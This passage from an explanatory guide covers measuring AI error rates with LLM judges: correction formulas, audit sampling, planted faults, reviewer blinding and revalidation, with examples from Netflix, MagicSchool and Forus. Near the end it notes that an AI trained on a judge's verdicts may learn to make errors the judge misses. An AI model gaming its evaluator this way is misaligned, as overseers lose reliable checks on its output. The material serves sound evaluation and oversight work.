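The correction divides by *R* − *F*, so it becomes unstable when the judge flags sound outputs almost as often as faulty ones. If the judge flags 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones, the difference is 0.75, and an error of one point in the share flagged changes the estimate by 1.3 points. If it flags 35% and 25%, the same error changes the estimate by 10 points.

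*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this weakness and a further problem in comparing two systems. A team can avoid the expense of labelling a separate calibration set for each system by measuring the judge once and using the same two rates for both, but this works only if the judge is equally good at judging both systems.

Suppose the shop compares two versions of its AI that are each wrong 10% of the time. The judge has its usual rates on the old version, but its false alarm rate rises to 8% on the new one because the replies are longer. It flags 12.5% of the old replies and 15.2% of the new ones. Correcting both with the old rates gives 10% and 13.6%, so the new version wrongly looks worse. With a weaker judge, whose rates are 50% and 20%, the same three-point rise in false alarms would create a false difference of nine points.

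Fiedler found much larger errors on real questions. Mistral Large judged the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row uses prediction-powered estimation, an alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
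|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate sets | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered (tuned), separate sets | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded the true difference. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*R* − *F* was 0.09) and did better on Qwen's (0.38). Using separate calibration sets removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. The best method still overstated Gemma's lead.

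Fiedler recommends reporting *R* − *F* for each system, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. These checks would have clearly shown a problem in biology. In mathematics, they looked acceptable, but the shared correction still found a difference between two nearly equal models. The checks also require human labels for both systems, so a shared set no longer saves much labelling.

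### Correcting the judge on a random sample

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the two rates. People label a random sample of the outputs being measured, and the difference between their verdicts and the judge's on that sample corrects the judge's overall figure:

estimate = share flagged overall + (share faulty in the sample − share flagged in the sample).

Suppose the judge flagged 12% of the 10,000 replies. Specialists read 200 of them and find 19 faulty (9.5%), while the judge flagged 25 of the same 200 (12.5%). The estimated error rate is 12% + (9.5% − 12.5%) = 9.0%. A bad judge doesn't bias this estimate, but can make it less precise than an estimate from the human sample alone.

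A tuned version, PPI++, avoids that by deciding how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = share faulty in the sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. For pass-or-fail verdicts on a large number of outputs, the best λ is about the error rate among flagged outputs minus the error rate among passed ones. If 16 of the 25 flagged replies and 3 of the 175 passed ones were faulty, λ is 0.64 − 0.02 = 0.62 and the estimate is 9.2%. The sample had a slightly higher share of flagged replies than the full set, so it probably had a slightly higher share of errors too, and the formula corrects for that.

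A one-line calculation gives the same answer. The judge flagged 12% of all replies and passed the other 88%. In the sample, people found faults in 64% of the flagged replies and 1.7% of the passed ones. The estimated error rate is therefore 0.12 × 64% + 0.88 × 1.7% = 9.2%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no standard method is more precise than this one in large samples. They also prove that the untuned formula is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. Their variance formulas give the following margins for the refund judge.

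| Method, with 200 randomly chosen human reviews and 10,000 judged replies | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±4.5 points |
| Human reviews alone | ±4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 points |

The gap in width between Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ intervals is larger with weak judges. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide when the judge had 60% recall and a 40% false alarm rate.

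They then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% confidence intervals were 27–30 points wide with PPI++, 35–44 with the untuned version and 76–96 with Rogan–Gladen. In some tests, the intervals around the judges' raw verdicts missed the true win rate every time.

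The comparison doesn't include an estimate from human labels alone. With only 41 to 49 labels per pair of models, the usual formula gives an interval about 23–26 points wide. So even with the best method, the judges, which were often close to guessing, seem to have saved no human work there.

### When Rogan–Gladen is still useful

The Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it remains valid when the calibration set contains a different share of errors from the outputs being measured, provided that the judge's two rates stay the same.

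For example, the shop might have added replies from old complaints to its calibration set, so that people label 50% of the set faulty and the judge flags 42.5%. The prediction-powered formula would add the 7.5-point difference to the 12% and give 19.5%, more than twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 9.3%.

The choice therefore depends mainly on where the labels come from. If the shop has labels for a fresh random sample of the replies it wants to measure, it should use PPI++. If it has only an older or deliberately unbalanced set, Rogan–Gladen is the better choice, although the two rates may have changed since that set was labeled or may differ for replies that led to complaints.

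*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes another method for use with very few human labels. It estimates the error rate together with the judge's recall and false alarm rate, but restricts those last two to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates steadier. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when it also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest.

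### Sampling some outputs more than others

A team may want to review some outputs more often than others, so the estimate has to allow for unequal chances of selection. Kim does this with a doubly robust estimator. For each output, let *g* be the human rating predicted from the judge's, *y* the actual human rating and π the chance of selecting that output for review. The estimate is the average, over all outputs, of

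*g* + (*y* − *g*)/π if a person reviewed the output, and *g* if nobody did.

If the shop reviews one in 50 passed replies and a specialist finds an error in one, the correction for that reply counts 50 times, because the reply also represents 49 others that nobody read.

A "doubly robust" estimate is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. Here the investigator sets the selection chances, so the estimate is valid even if the judge is poor. Like the other methods, it is still affected by the reviewers' mistakes.

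### How many human reviews are enough?

Kim turns the variance of this estimator into a planning formula. Let *H* be the number of human reviews the team would need without a judge, *N* the number of judged outputs, and *v* the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. The number of human reviews needed with the judge is

*n* = *N* × (1 − *v*) / (*N*/*H* − *v*).

To match the precision of 200 human reviews when *v* is 70%, a team with 2,000 judged outputs needs 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7), or 65 reviews. The table gives other cases, all matching 200 reviews.

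| Variance explained by the judge | 400 judged outputs | 2,000 judged outputs | Unlimited judged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 70% | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 90% | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The last column is the minimum number of human reviews needed, *H* × (1 − *v*), no matter how many outputs the judge rates. When the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variance, only human reviews can provide information about the other 30%. Averaging that 30% over 60 reviews gives the same precision as averaging the full variance over 200. Most of the savings come early, and going from 2,000 judged outputs to 20,000 saves only four more reviews.

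For pass-or-fail verdicts, *v* is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, so we can calculate it for judges whose results appeared earlier to check whether 70% is realistic.

| Judge | Agreement with the standard | True error rate | Variance explained | Fewest reviews to match 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic judge | 93% | 28% | 70% | 60 |
| Refund judge (invented) | 94% | 9% | 45% | 110 |
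| Solar-cell judge | 86% | 80% | 33% | 134 |
| Judge B (invented) | 95% | 5% | 27% | 146 |
| Judge A (invented), which passes everything | 95% | 5% | 0% | 200 |

The Mayo Clinic judge reaches 70%, but the two judges with the highest agreement save the least. The saving also shrinks as a system improves. For example, if the refund judge kept its two rates while the true error rate fell to 1%, it would explain only about 10% of the variance.

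If a pilot study overstates *v*, the team will collect too few reviews. For example, if a team plans for a *v* of 70% and collects 65 reviews, but *v* is actually 50%, its estimate is only as precise as one from 126 human reviews. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values.

Two hundred reviews may be too few in any case. At an error rate of 9.3%, they give a margin of plus or minus four percentage points, which is too wide to detect a fall to 7%. To narrow the margin to one point, the shop would need about 3,250 human reviews without a judge, or about 1,800 with the refund judge's verdicts on 100,000 replies. The percentage saved is much the same as before, but it now amounts to about 1,450 reviews.

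### Reviewing more where the judge is weak

A judge often predicts human ratings better on some kinds of output than on others. In one of Kim's examples, the judge explains 80% of the variance in one group of 500 outputs and 30% in another. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews without the judge then takes at least 94 reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Reviewing the same share of both groups would take about 102. A badly chosen split takes 195, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second, which is more than twice the minimum.

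The saving from a good split is therefore modest. Kim finds that it reaches 12.9% when the judge explains 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other, but barely exceeds 2% when the figures are 60% and 30%. The saving is largest when the judge does well on most outputs, because sampling all outputs equally would then put most human reviews where they add little information.

The judge's verdict is a useful way to divide the outputs. For the refund judge, 38% of flagged replies are sound but only 2% of passed ones are faulty, so a flag leaves much more doubt than a pass. The best split of 200 reviews is therefore about 63 flagged replies and 137 passed ones, although the judge flags only 12% of replies. This split reduces the margin of error from 3.0 points to 2.6.

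If specialists already read every flagged reply before it goes out, the shop knows how many of those are faulty, so it needs a random sample only of the passed replies. But a sample of 200 would contain about four errors on average, so the shop would need a larger one to learn much about what the judge misses.

### A limit when the judge is no better than the system

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves another bound on the saving. If the judge agrees with the correct verdicts at least half the time, and the system is right at least as often as the judge agrees with them, then the judge's verdicts explain at most 50% of the variance. So no unbiased method that uses a random sample of human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge reads.

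Judge B, for example, agrees with people on 95% of replies, and the shop's AI is right on 95%, so the judge makes as many mistakes as the AI does. Half of the judge's 60 flags are false alarms. The limit would allow it to halve the number of reviews, but it cuts them by only 27%.

The limit is looser if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes half as many, the number of labels needed could in theory fall to a quarter, and if it makes a quarter as many, to an eighth. The Mayo Clinic judge got about 7% of its verdicts wrong on an assistant that was wrong 28% of the time, which is how it could cut reviews by 70%.

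Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and on MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the best possible saving stayed below half except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, it was often far below half. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. These models are old, but the same limit applies when a newer judge assesses a system as capable as itself.

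They also show how a judge can rank systems in the wrong order. For example, several systems might answer yes-or-no questions correctly whenever the judge would, and sometimes when it wouldn't. The best system then disagrees with the judge most often, because it correctly answers the most questions that the judge would get wrong. If the judge marks every disagreement as an error, the best system ranks last.

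The theorem assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. This is reasonable for a judge that has to answer the question from memory, but it may not hold for the refund judge, which can check outputs against the policy and the order record. Good source material can therefore reduce both the number of human labels needed and the number of missed errors.

The limit also applies only to measuring the overall error rate, and not to choosing which replies a specialist should read.

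## Checking the judge once it is in use

Once the refund judge is live, specialists read the replies it flags, and the rest go straight to customers. After a month, the specialists will have a list of faulty replies the judge caught and sound ones it flagged by mistake. However long they continue, the list won't include any faulty replies the judge passed, because the specialists never see those.

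A judge can look good on such a list and still miss most errors. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 language models as judges of feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but caught under 25% of the incorrect feedback. If the refund judge performed similarly and 100 of 1,000 replies were faulty, it would flag about 25 faulty replies and 36 sound ones. The specialists would find that about two in five flags were right, which seems respectable, but 75 faulty replies would have gone out.

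*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a team with good reason to concentrate on flags. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, used a second model to re-examine all 140,000 failures from 2.5 million evaluations, and it did not confirm 94% of them. The team then softened many of its rubrics, chose a judge model for each type of fault, and in most cases ran the judge three to five times, raising a flag only if every run found the fault. On a benchmark, the share of flags that were right rose from 0.6% to 49%.

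This saved the analysts a lot of wasted reading, but it doesn't show whether the outputs that passed contained errors. Requiring every run to agree before flagging a fault can also let errors through. If each run catches a fault 90% of the time and the runs are independent, all five runs catch it only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Runs of the same model tend to repeat each other, so the judge probably misses fewer faults than this, but measuring how many would require checking outputs that passed.

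### How many passed replies to read

The shop therefore needs to draw a random audit sample from the replies the judge has already passed. If specialists read *n* of these and find no errors, the shop can repeat the calculation that set the confidence threshold, this time at 95% confidence, and conclude that the error rate among passed replies is below roughly 3/*n*.

| Passed replies read, none faulty | Error rate is probably below | Chance of finding none if 1 in 1,000 is faulty |
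|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Finding no faults in a sample of 300 passed replies is good evidence that fewer than 1% of passed replies are faulty, but weak evidence that almost none are. If one in 1,000 is faulty and the judge passes 10,000 replies a week, about ten faulty replies go out weekly, and about three in four samples of 300 will contain none of them.

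Weekly samples can be combined, so ten clean weeks of 300 replies each support a limit of 0.1%. This only works if the judge, the shop's AI and the customers' questions have stayed much the same over those weeks.

### What selective labels do to the figures

When people choose which outputs to label based on the judge's verdict, the labels give a distorted measure of its performance. In the earlier example, 140 of the 1,500 replies are faulty. The judge flags 112 of the faulty replies and 68 sound ones. Specialists read all 180 flagged replies and a random tenth of the 1,320 passed ones, and find three faulty replies in that tenth. The shop could calculate error recall from these labels in three ways.

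| Method | Faulty replies counted | Error recall |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the flagged replies | 112 | 100% |
| Pool everything that people read | 115 | 97% |
| Count each passed reply ten times | 142 | 79% |

The true figure is 80%. Pooling the labels looks reasonable, but it greatly underweights the passed replies.

The shop can use weighting here because it knows the chance of selection, which it wouldn't know if reviewers picked what to read. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that people tend to review fluent or important outputs and skip the weak and ambiguous ones. This leaves a small set of confirmed good examples and a large unlabelled pile that mixes good and bad. Treating the whole pile as bad would bias the results.

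Their method corrects a judge that chooses between two answers. It represents each choice by the difference between the two answers' internal representations in a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. It then matches unlabelled choices to ones that people have confirmed, but only as many as it expects to be right, and reverses the choices that match poorly. With Mistral-7B as the judge, agreement with people rose by 8 to 26 points across six types of question. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by 2 to 7 points on four types and fell slightly on the other two. With a third small model, it fell by 12 points on one type.

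These results don't show that the method corrects for selective labelling. The researchers took comparisons that people had already labelled and split them at random, so the confirmed examples were typical of the rest. They also used the labelled cases to estimate how many of the judge's choices were right. If reviewers had picked the easy cases, that estimate would have been too high. A random audit sample avoids this problem, and a team that has one may not need the method.

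### Planting errors

Random samples reveal rare, serious errors slowly. If one passed reply in 10,000 wrongly refuses a refund for a faulty product, a weekly sample of 300 will include such a reply about once every 33 weeks. The shop can learn sooner whether the judge would catch this error if it writes some replies that contain the error and runs the judge on them.

Forus' *How we evaluate our LLM judge* gives an example. Forus prepares requests for insurers to cover specialist medicines, and its judge checks the answers on each form against the patient's record. Forus already had a set of answers that experts had confirmed as correct. A model with access to the patient's record replaced about 30% of the answers on each form with plausible wrong ones. Forus then ran the judge on the original form to measure false alarms and on the altered form to measure error recall. Both runs use the same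 patient record, so any difference in the results comes from the answers.

In one case, the model changed a diagnosis from Crohn's disease to ulcerative colitis. The judge flagged both the diagnosis and an unaltered answer listing symptoms typical of Crohn's, because the two no longer matched. Forus counts these two kinds of detection separately so that one planted error can't count as two successes. It also found that simply changing a yes to a no tested little clinical judgment.

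The shop could plant faults of different severity in replies that specialists have confirmed as sound.

| Severity | Sound reply | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | "Please post the jacket within 14 days" | Changes 14 days to 21 |
| Costly | "We'll give you £80 in store credit" | Promises £80 back to the card |
| Serious | "The zip is faulty, so you can have a refund" | Refuses because it was a sale item |

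The audit should report error recall for each level separately. If the judge caught all of about 60 faults planted at a level, that would support a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The altered replies must stay in a test system so that no customer receives one.

However, planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. Rohlfs and colleagues tested MagicSchool's judges on 570 invented severe failures, and the judges caught them all. But the team had designed every failure to be unambiguous and discarded borderline ones. It had also accepted judges of the most critical faults only if they caught every case, so those judges were guaranteed a perfect score. One type of failure had only 12 cases, so catching all of them is compatible with a recall as low as 73.5%.

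Forus says that real mistakes are subtler and more idiosyncratic than any its model generates, and it doesn't publish its recall figures. Among other remedies, it plans to base planted errors on confirmed mistakes from live use. The refund shop could do the same with old complaints. Planted errors can clearly show that a judge is inadequate, but an audit sample is still needed even if the judge catches them all.

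### Keeping the verdict from the reviewer

As in the validation study, a specialist auditing the judge may simply follow its "pass" if they have already seen it. The audit will then show excellent agreement and find few of the judge's mistakes.

Medical trials deal with a similar problem by not telling the clinicians who assess patients which treatment each patient received. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, applied this idea to language-model judges. Six judges rated the same answers with and without seeing the opinions of six invented people. Seeing the opinions changed the ratings, though not in the same direction for every judge. Because the judges were models, the experiment doesn't measure how far a specialist would follow a judge's verdict. But it shows why an assessor's agreement is hard to interpret once the assessor has seen someone else's opinion.

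The shop can measure the effect on its own specialists. It could plant faults in 200 replies, then show the specialists half of them with a false "pass" from the judge and half with no verdict. If they catch 90 of the 100 without a verdict but only 75 of the 100 with one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Hiding the judge's verdict and quotes makes review much slower. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a Chrome for Developers guide, suggests having experts correct labels drafted by a model, because checking is quicker than judging from scratch. That is reasonable for flagged replies, where the aim is to fix the reply, but it is a bad way to audit the judge. For the audit sample, specialists should record their own verdict before seeing the judge's. The shop should also mix passed and flagged replies in one queue, since separate queues would reveal the verdict.

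Reviewers who rarely find a fault may also start to read less carefully, or get out of practice at recognising faults. If one passed reply in 1,000 is faulty, a specialist who reads 300 a week will come across a fault only about every three weeks. Mixing planted faults into the queue gives reviewers something to find and shows how many they miss. If they catch only 80% of planted faults, and real faults are equally hard to spot, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper limit on the fault rate of about 1.25% rather than 1%.

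The same guide suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10% of cases a week later, without seeing the earlier labels. If the expert changes many of them, the rubric is unclear or the expert is inconsistent, and in either case the judge's apparent mistakes are worth rechecking.

### Testing again after a change

At MagicSchool, the share of outputs that passed a factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in one day because a vendor had upgraded the model behind the judge. The outputs hadn't become worse, but the team spent considerable time establishing the cause.

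With a fixed set of test cases, the shop would have found the cause quickly. The outputs in such a set never change, so if the verdicts change, the judge has changed. The shop could run a few hundred labelled replies through the refund judge every day. This check matters even more if an upgrade makes the judge too lenient, because flags would fall and the shop might well conclude that its AI had improved.

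Fixed cases can't show that customers have started asking different questions, so the shop also needs people to keep checking a regular sample. After some changes, the shop needs to validate the judge again before relying on it.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model behind the judge | Verdicts shift in either direction | Rerun the fixed cases and label a fresh sample |
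| New judge prompt or rubric | A fix for one kind of reply breaks another | Rerun the fixed cases and planted faults, then label a fresh sample |
| New returns policy | Old labels are wrong, and the judge may apply old rules differently | Relabel the affected cases, rerun all of them and label a fresh sample |
| New version of the shop's AI | It makes errors that the judge has never met | Label a fresh sample and enlarge the audit |
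| New customers, such as a launch abroad | Their language and problems differ | Have specialists read all their replies at first |

The entry on policy is needed because adding a rule about gift cards can affect verdicts about sale items. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges checking a long set of rules often miss a violation they catch when checking the broken rule alone. One AI response said that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and didn't suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 ruled that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice, but when the same rule was part of a much larger document, the model found no violation. Every model the researchers tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, and the inconsistency was nearly always towards leniency.

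Clearer rules and further training helped the judges, but asking them to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. For its most expensive errors, the shop could also run a separate judge that checks only the relevant rule.

### Google's guidance on auditing judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. Under this method, teams run the judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores are stable. They also compare it with human experts using chance-corrected measures. Finally, they use several judges, either giving each a single criterion or having at least two models assess the same output and watching for disagreement.

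This advice is sensible, but some parts are stronger than others. As Norman and colleagues found, a stability check can rule out a judge but can't show that its judgments are right. The shop should also report error recall alongside any chance-corrected measure.

Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice deterioration without immediate human review. This works if only one of the models changes. A second judge from another vendor, for example, would probably have exposed MagicSchool's problem on the first day. But two judges that share a blind spot will miss the same errors and still agree. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026), an article from Amazon, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, but that doesn't reveal the errors they all miss. Teams therefore have to keep comparing the judge with human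 experts after launch, using fresh outputs that include some the judge passed.

### Netflix's weekly check

Netflix has published an unusually complete account of such a routine. Its AI writes short messages that recommend a title by comparing it with something the viewer has watched, and three judges each check one essential criterion. If a message fails, the AI rewrites it using the judge's reason for failing it, up to three times, and Netflix drops the message if it still fails. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, report that the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of messages a week during a five-week trial on Netflix's mobile app.

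Each week, people re-rated about 300 messages. The sample included messages that passed at once, messages that passed after a rewrite and messages that Netflix dropped, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rated each message, and the majority verdict served as the standard. Netflix then scored the judge and every rater against that standard. An alert follows if the judge's score on any measure falls below

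average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

If three raters catch 90%, 85% and 80% of the faulty messages, the average is 85% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge must catch 75%, two standard deviations below the average. If they catch 95%, 85% and 75%, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 10 points, so the judge needs only 65%. The lower threshold is fair when the messages were hard to assess, since a judge could miss a fixed threshold because of that difficulty. But one careless rater also lowers the threshold. For a task with more at stake, it would be wise to add a fixed minimum.

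Netflix also checks the judge's reasons, because the AI uses them to rewrite failed messages and a wrong reason can lead it to fix the wrong thing. Suppose people fail 100 messages, and the judge fails 90 of them but gives the same reason as the people for only 72. Its error recall is 90%, and its agreement on reasons is 72%. A second model compares the judge's reasons with those people gave. Its decisions matched those of trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs, but it comes from the same model family as the judge and might share some of its mistakes.

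After an alert, software proposes a new rubric, which a person has to approve. Netflix keeps the old rubric in case it needs to switch back. No alert occurred during the trial, so Netflix has not yet used this part of the process on live traffic.

The human reviewers found problems even without an alert. They noticed comparisons between stand-up specials that shared labels but came from very different cultural contexts, and confusing messages that met every criterion. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of the company's blog post of 14 October, adds that some messages satisfied a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "exciting". The agreement figures didn't reveal these problems because the rubric was at fault. When a problem recurred, Netflix's experts revised the guidelines that both the raters and the judges follow.

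A sample of 300 is small for this volume. If 200 of the messages had gone to viewers and raters found no faults in them, the true error rate could still be 1.5%, or 3,000 faulty messages in every 200,000. Netflix can tolerate that rate because a poor comparison between two films does little harm. An insurer using the same routine would need a much larger sample or many more weeks of checks.

### When to return to full review

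The shop should decide before launch what would make it stop relying on the judge, because after launch it can always find a reason to wait another week. If 2% of the replies that the refund judge passes are normally faulty, a weekly sample of 300 will contain six faulty replies on average. The shop could set a rule that specialists go back to reading every reply if a sample contains 12 or more faulty ones.

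With this rule, chance alone would trigger a return to full review in about 2% of weeks. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the rule would trigger full review in the first week just over half the time, and if the rate tripled to 6%, about 95% of the time. Lowering the limit from 12 would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

Serious errors need a stricter rule. If the judge passes even one wrongful refusal of a refund for a faulty product, that could be enough for specialists to read every refusal until they know why it did. They don't need to read the postage advice. A failed revalidation, or a large unexplained change in the judge's results on the fixed cases, should also trigger a review.

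The rule works only if enough specialists are available to do the reading. Full review takes 20 specialists at 10,000 replies a week and 100 reviews per person per day. If the shop has moved most of them to other work, it also needs a fallback, such as holding the affected replies or switching off its AI for that type of question.

### When the judge also trains the system

A judge can stop being a useful check if the shop uses its verdicts to improve the AI, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

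In the same 1,500 replies, the judge catches 112 faults and misses 28. If the shop trains its AI on the judge's verdicts until the AI no longer makes those 112 mistakes, only the 28 remain, and the judge passes all of them. The judge's error recall falls from 80% to zero. It now flags only sound replies, about 5% of the total, which is its usual false alarm rate. Correcting that 5% with the judge's old recall and false alarm rate would give an estimated error rate of about zero, when the true rate is 1.9%.

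The training was still worthwhile in this example because it cut the error rate from 9.3% to 1.9%. But the shop can no longer use the judge to find the remaining errors. The AI might also learn to make more of the errors that the judge misses, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts.

Choosing among drafts has a similar effect without any training. Suppose the judge misses 20% of faulty replies and the AI gets three chances to rewrite a reply that fails. If all four drafts were faulty and the judge's misses were independent, a faulty reply would pass 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). This is an extreme case, because good feedback should fix many of the faults. At Netflix, over half of the weakest AI model's messages still failed after 12 rewrites, so repeated attempts didn't easily get past the judge. But a team that allows rewrites should still audit the replies that passed only after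 being rewritten, as Netflix does.

Kong and colleagues recommend using one judge for several purposes to save work, and they suggest that theirs could later help train the AI that writes the messages. They also add each week's human ratings to the data for tuning the judge. Both practices are efficient, but ratings used for tuning no longer test the judge independently, and a judge used to train the AI can't independently check that AI's messages. Netflix would still have new human ratings each week. A team in this position should score the judge against those ratings before using them for training, and should reserve some labelled cases that are never used to train the judge or the AI. A second judge that isn't used in training would also help, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.
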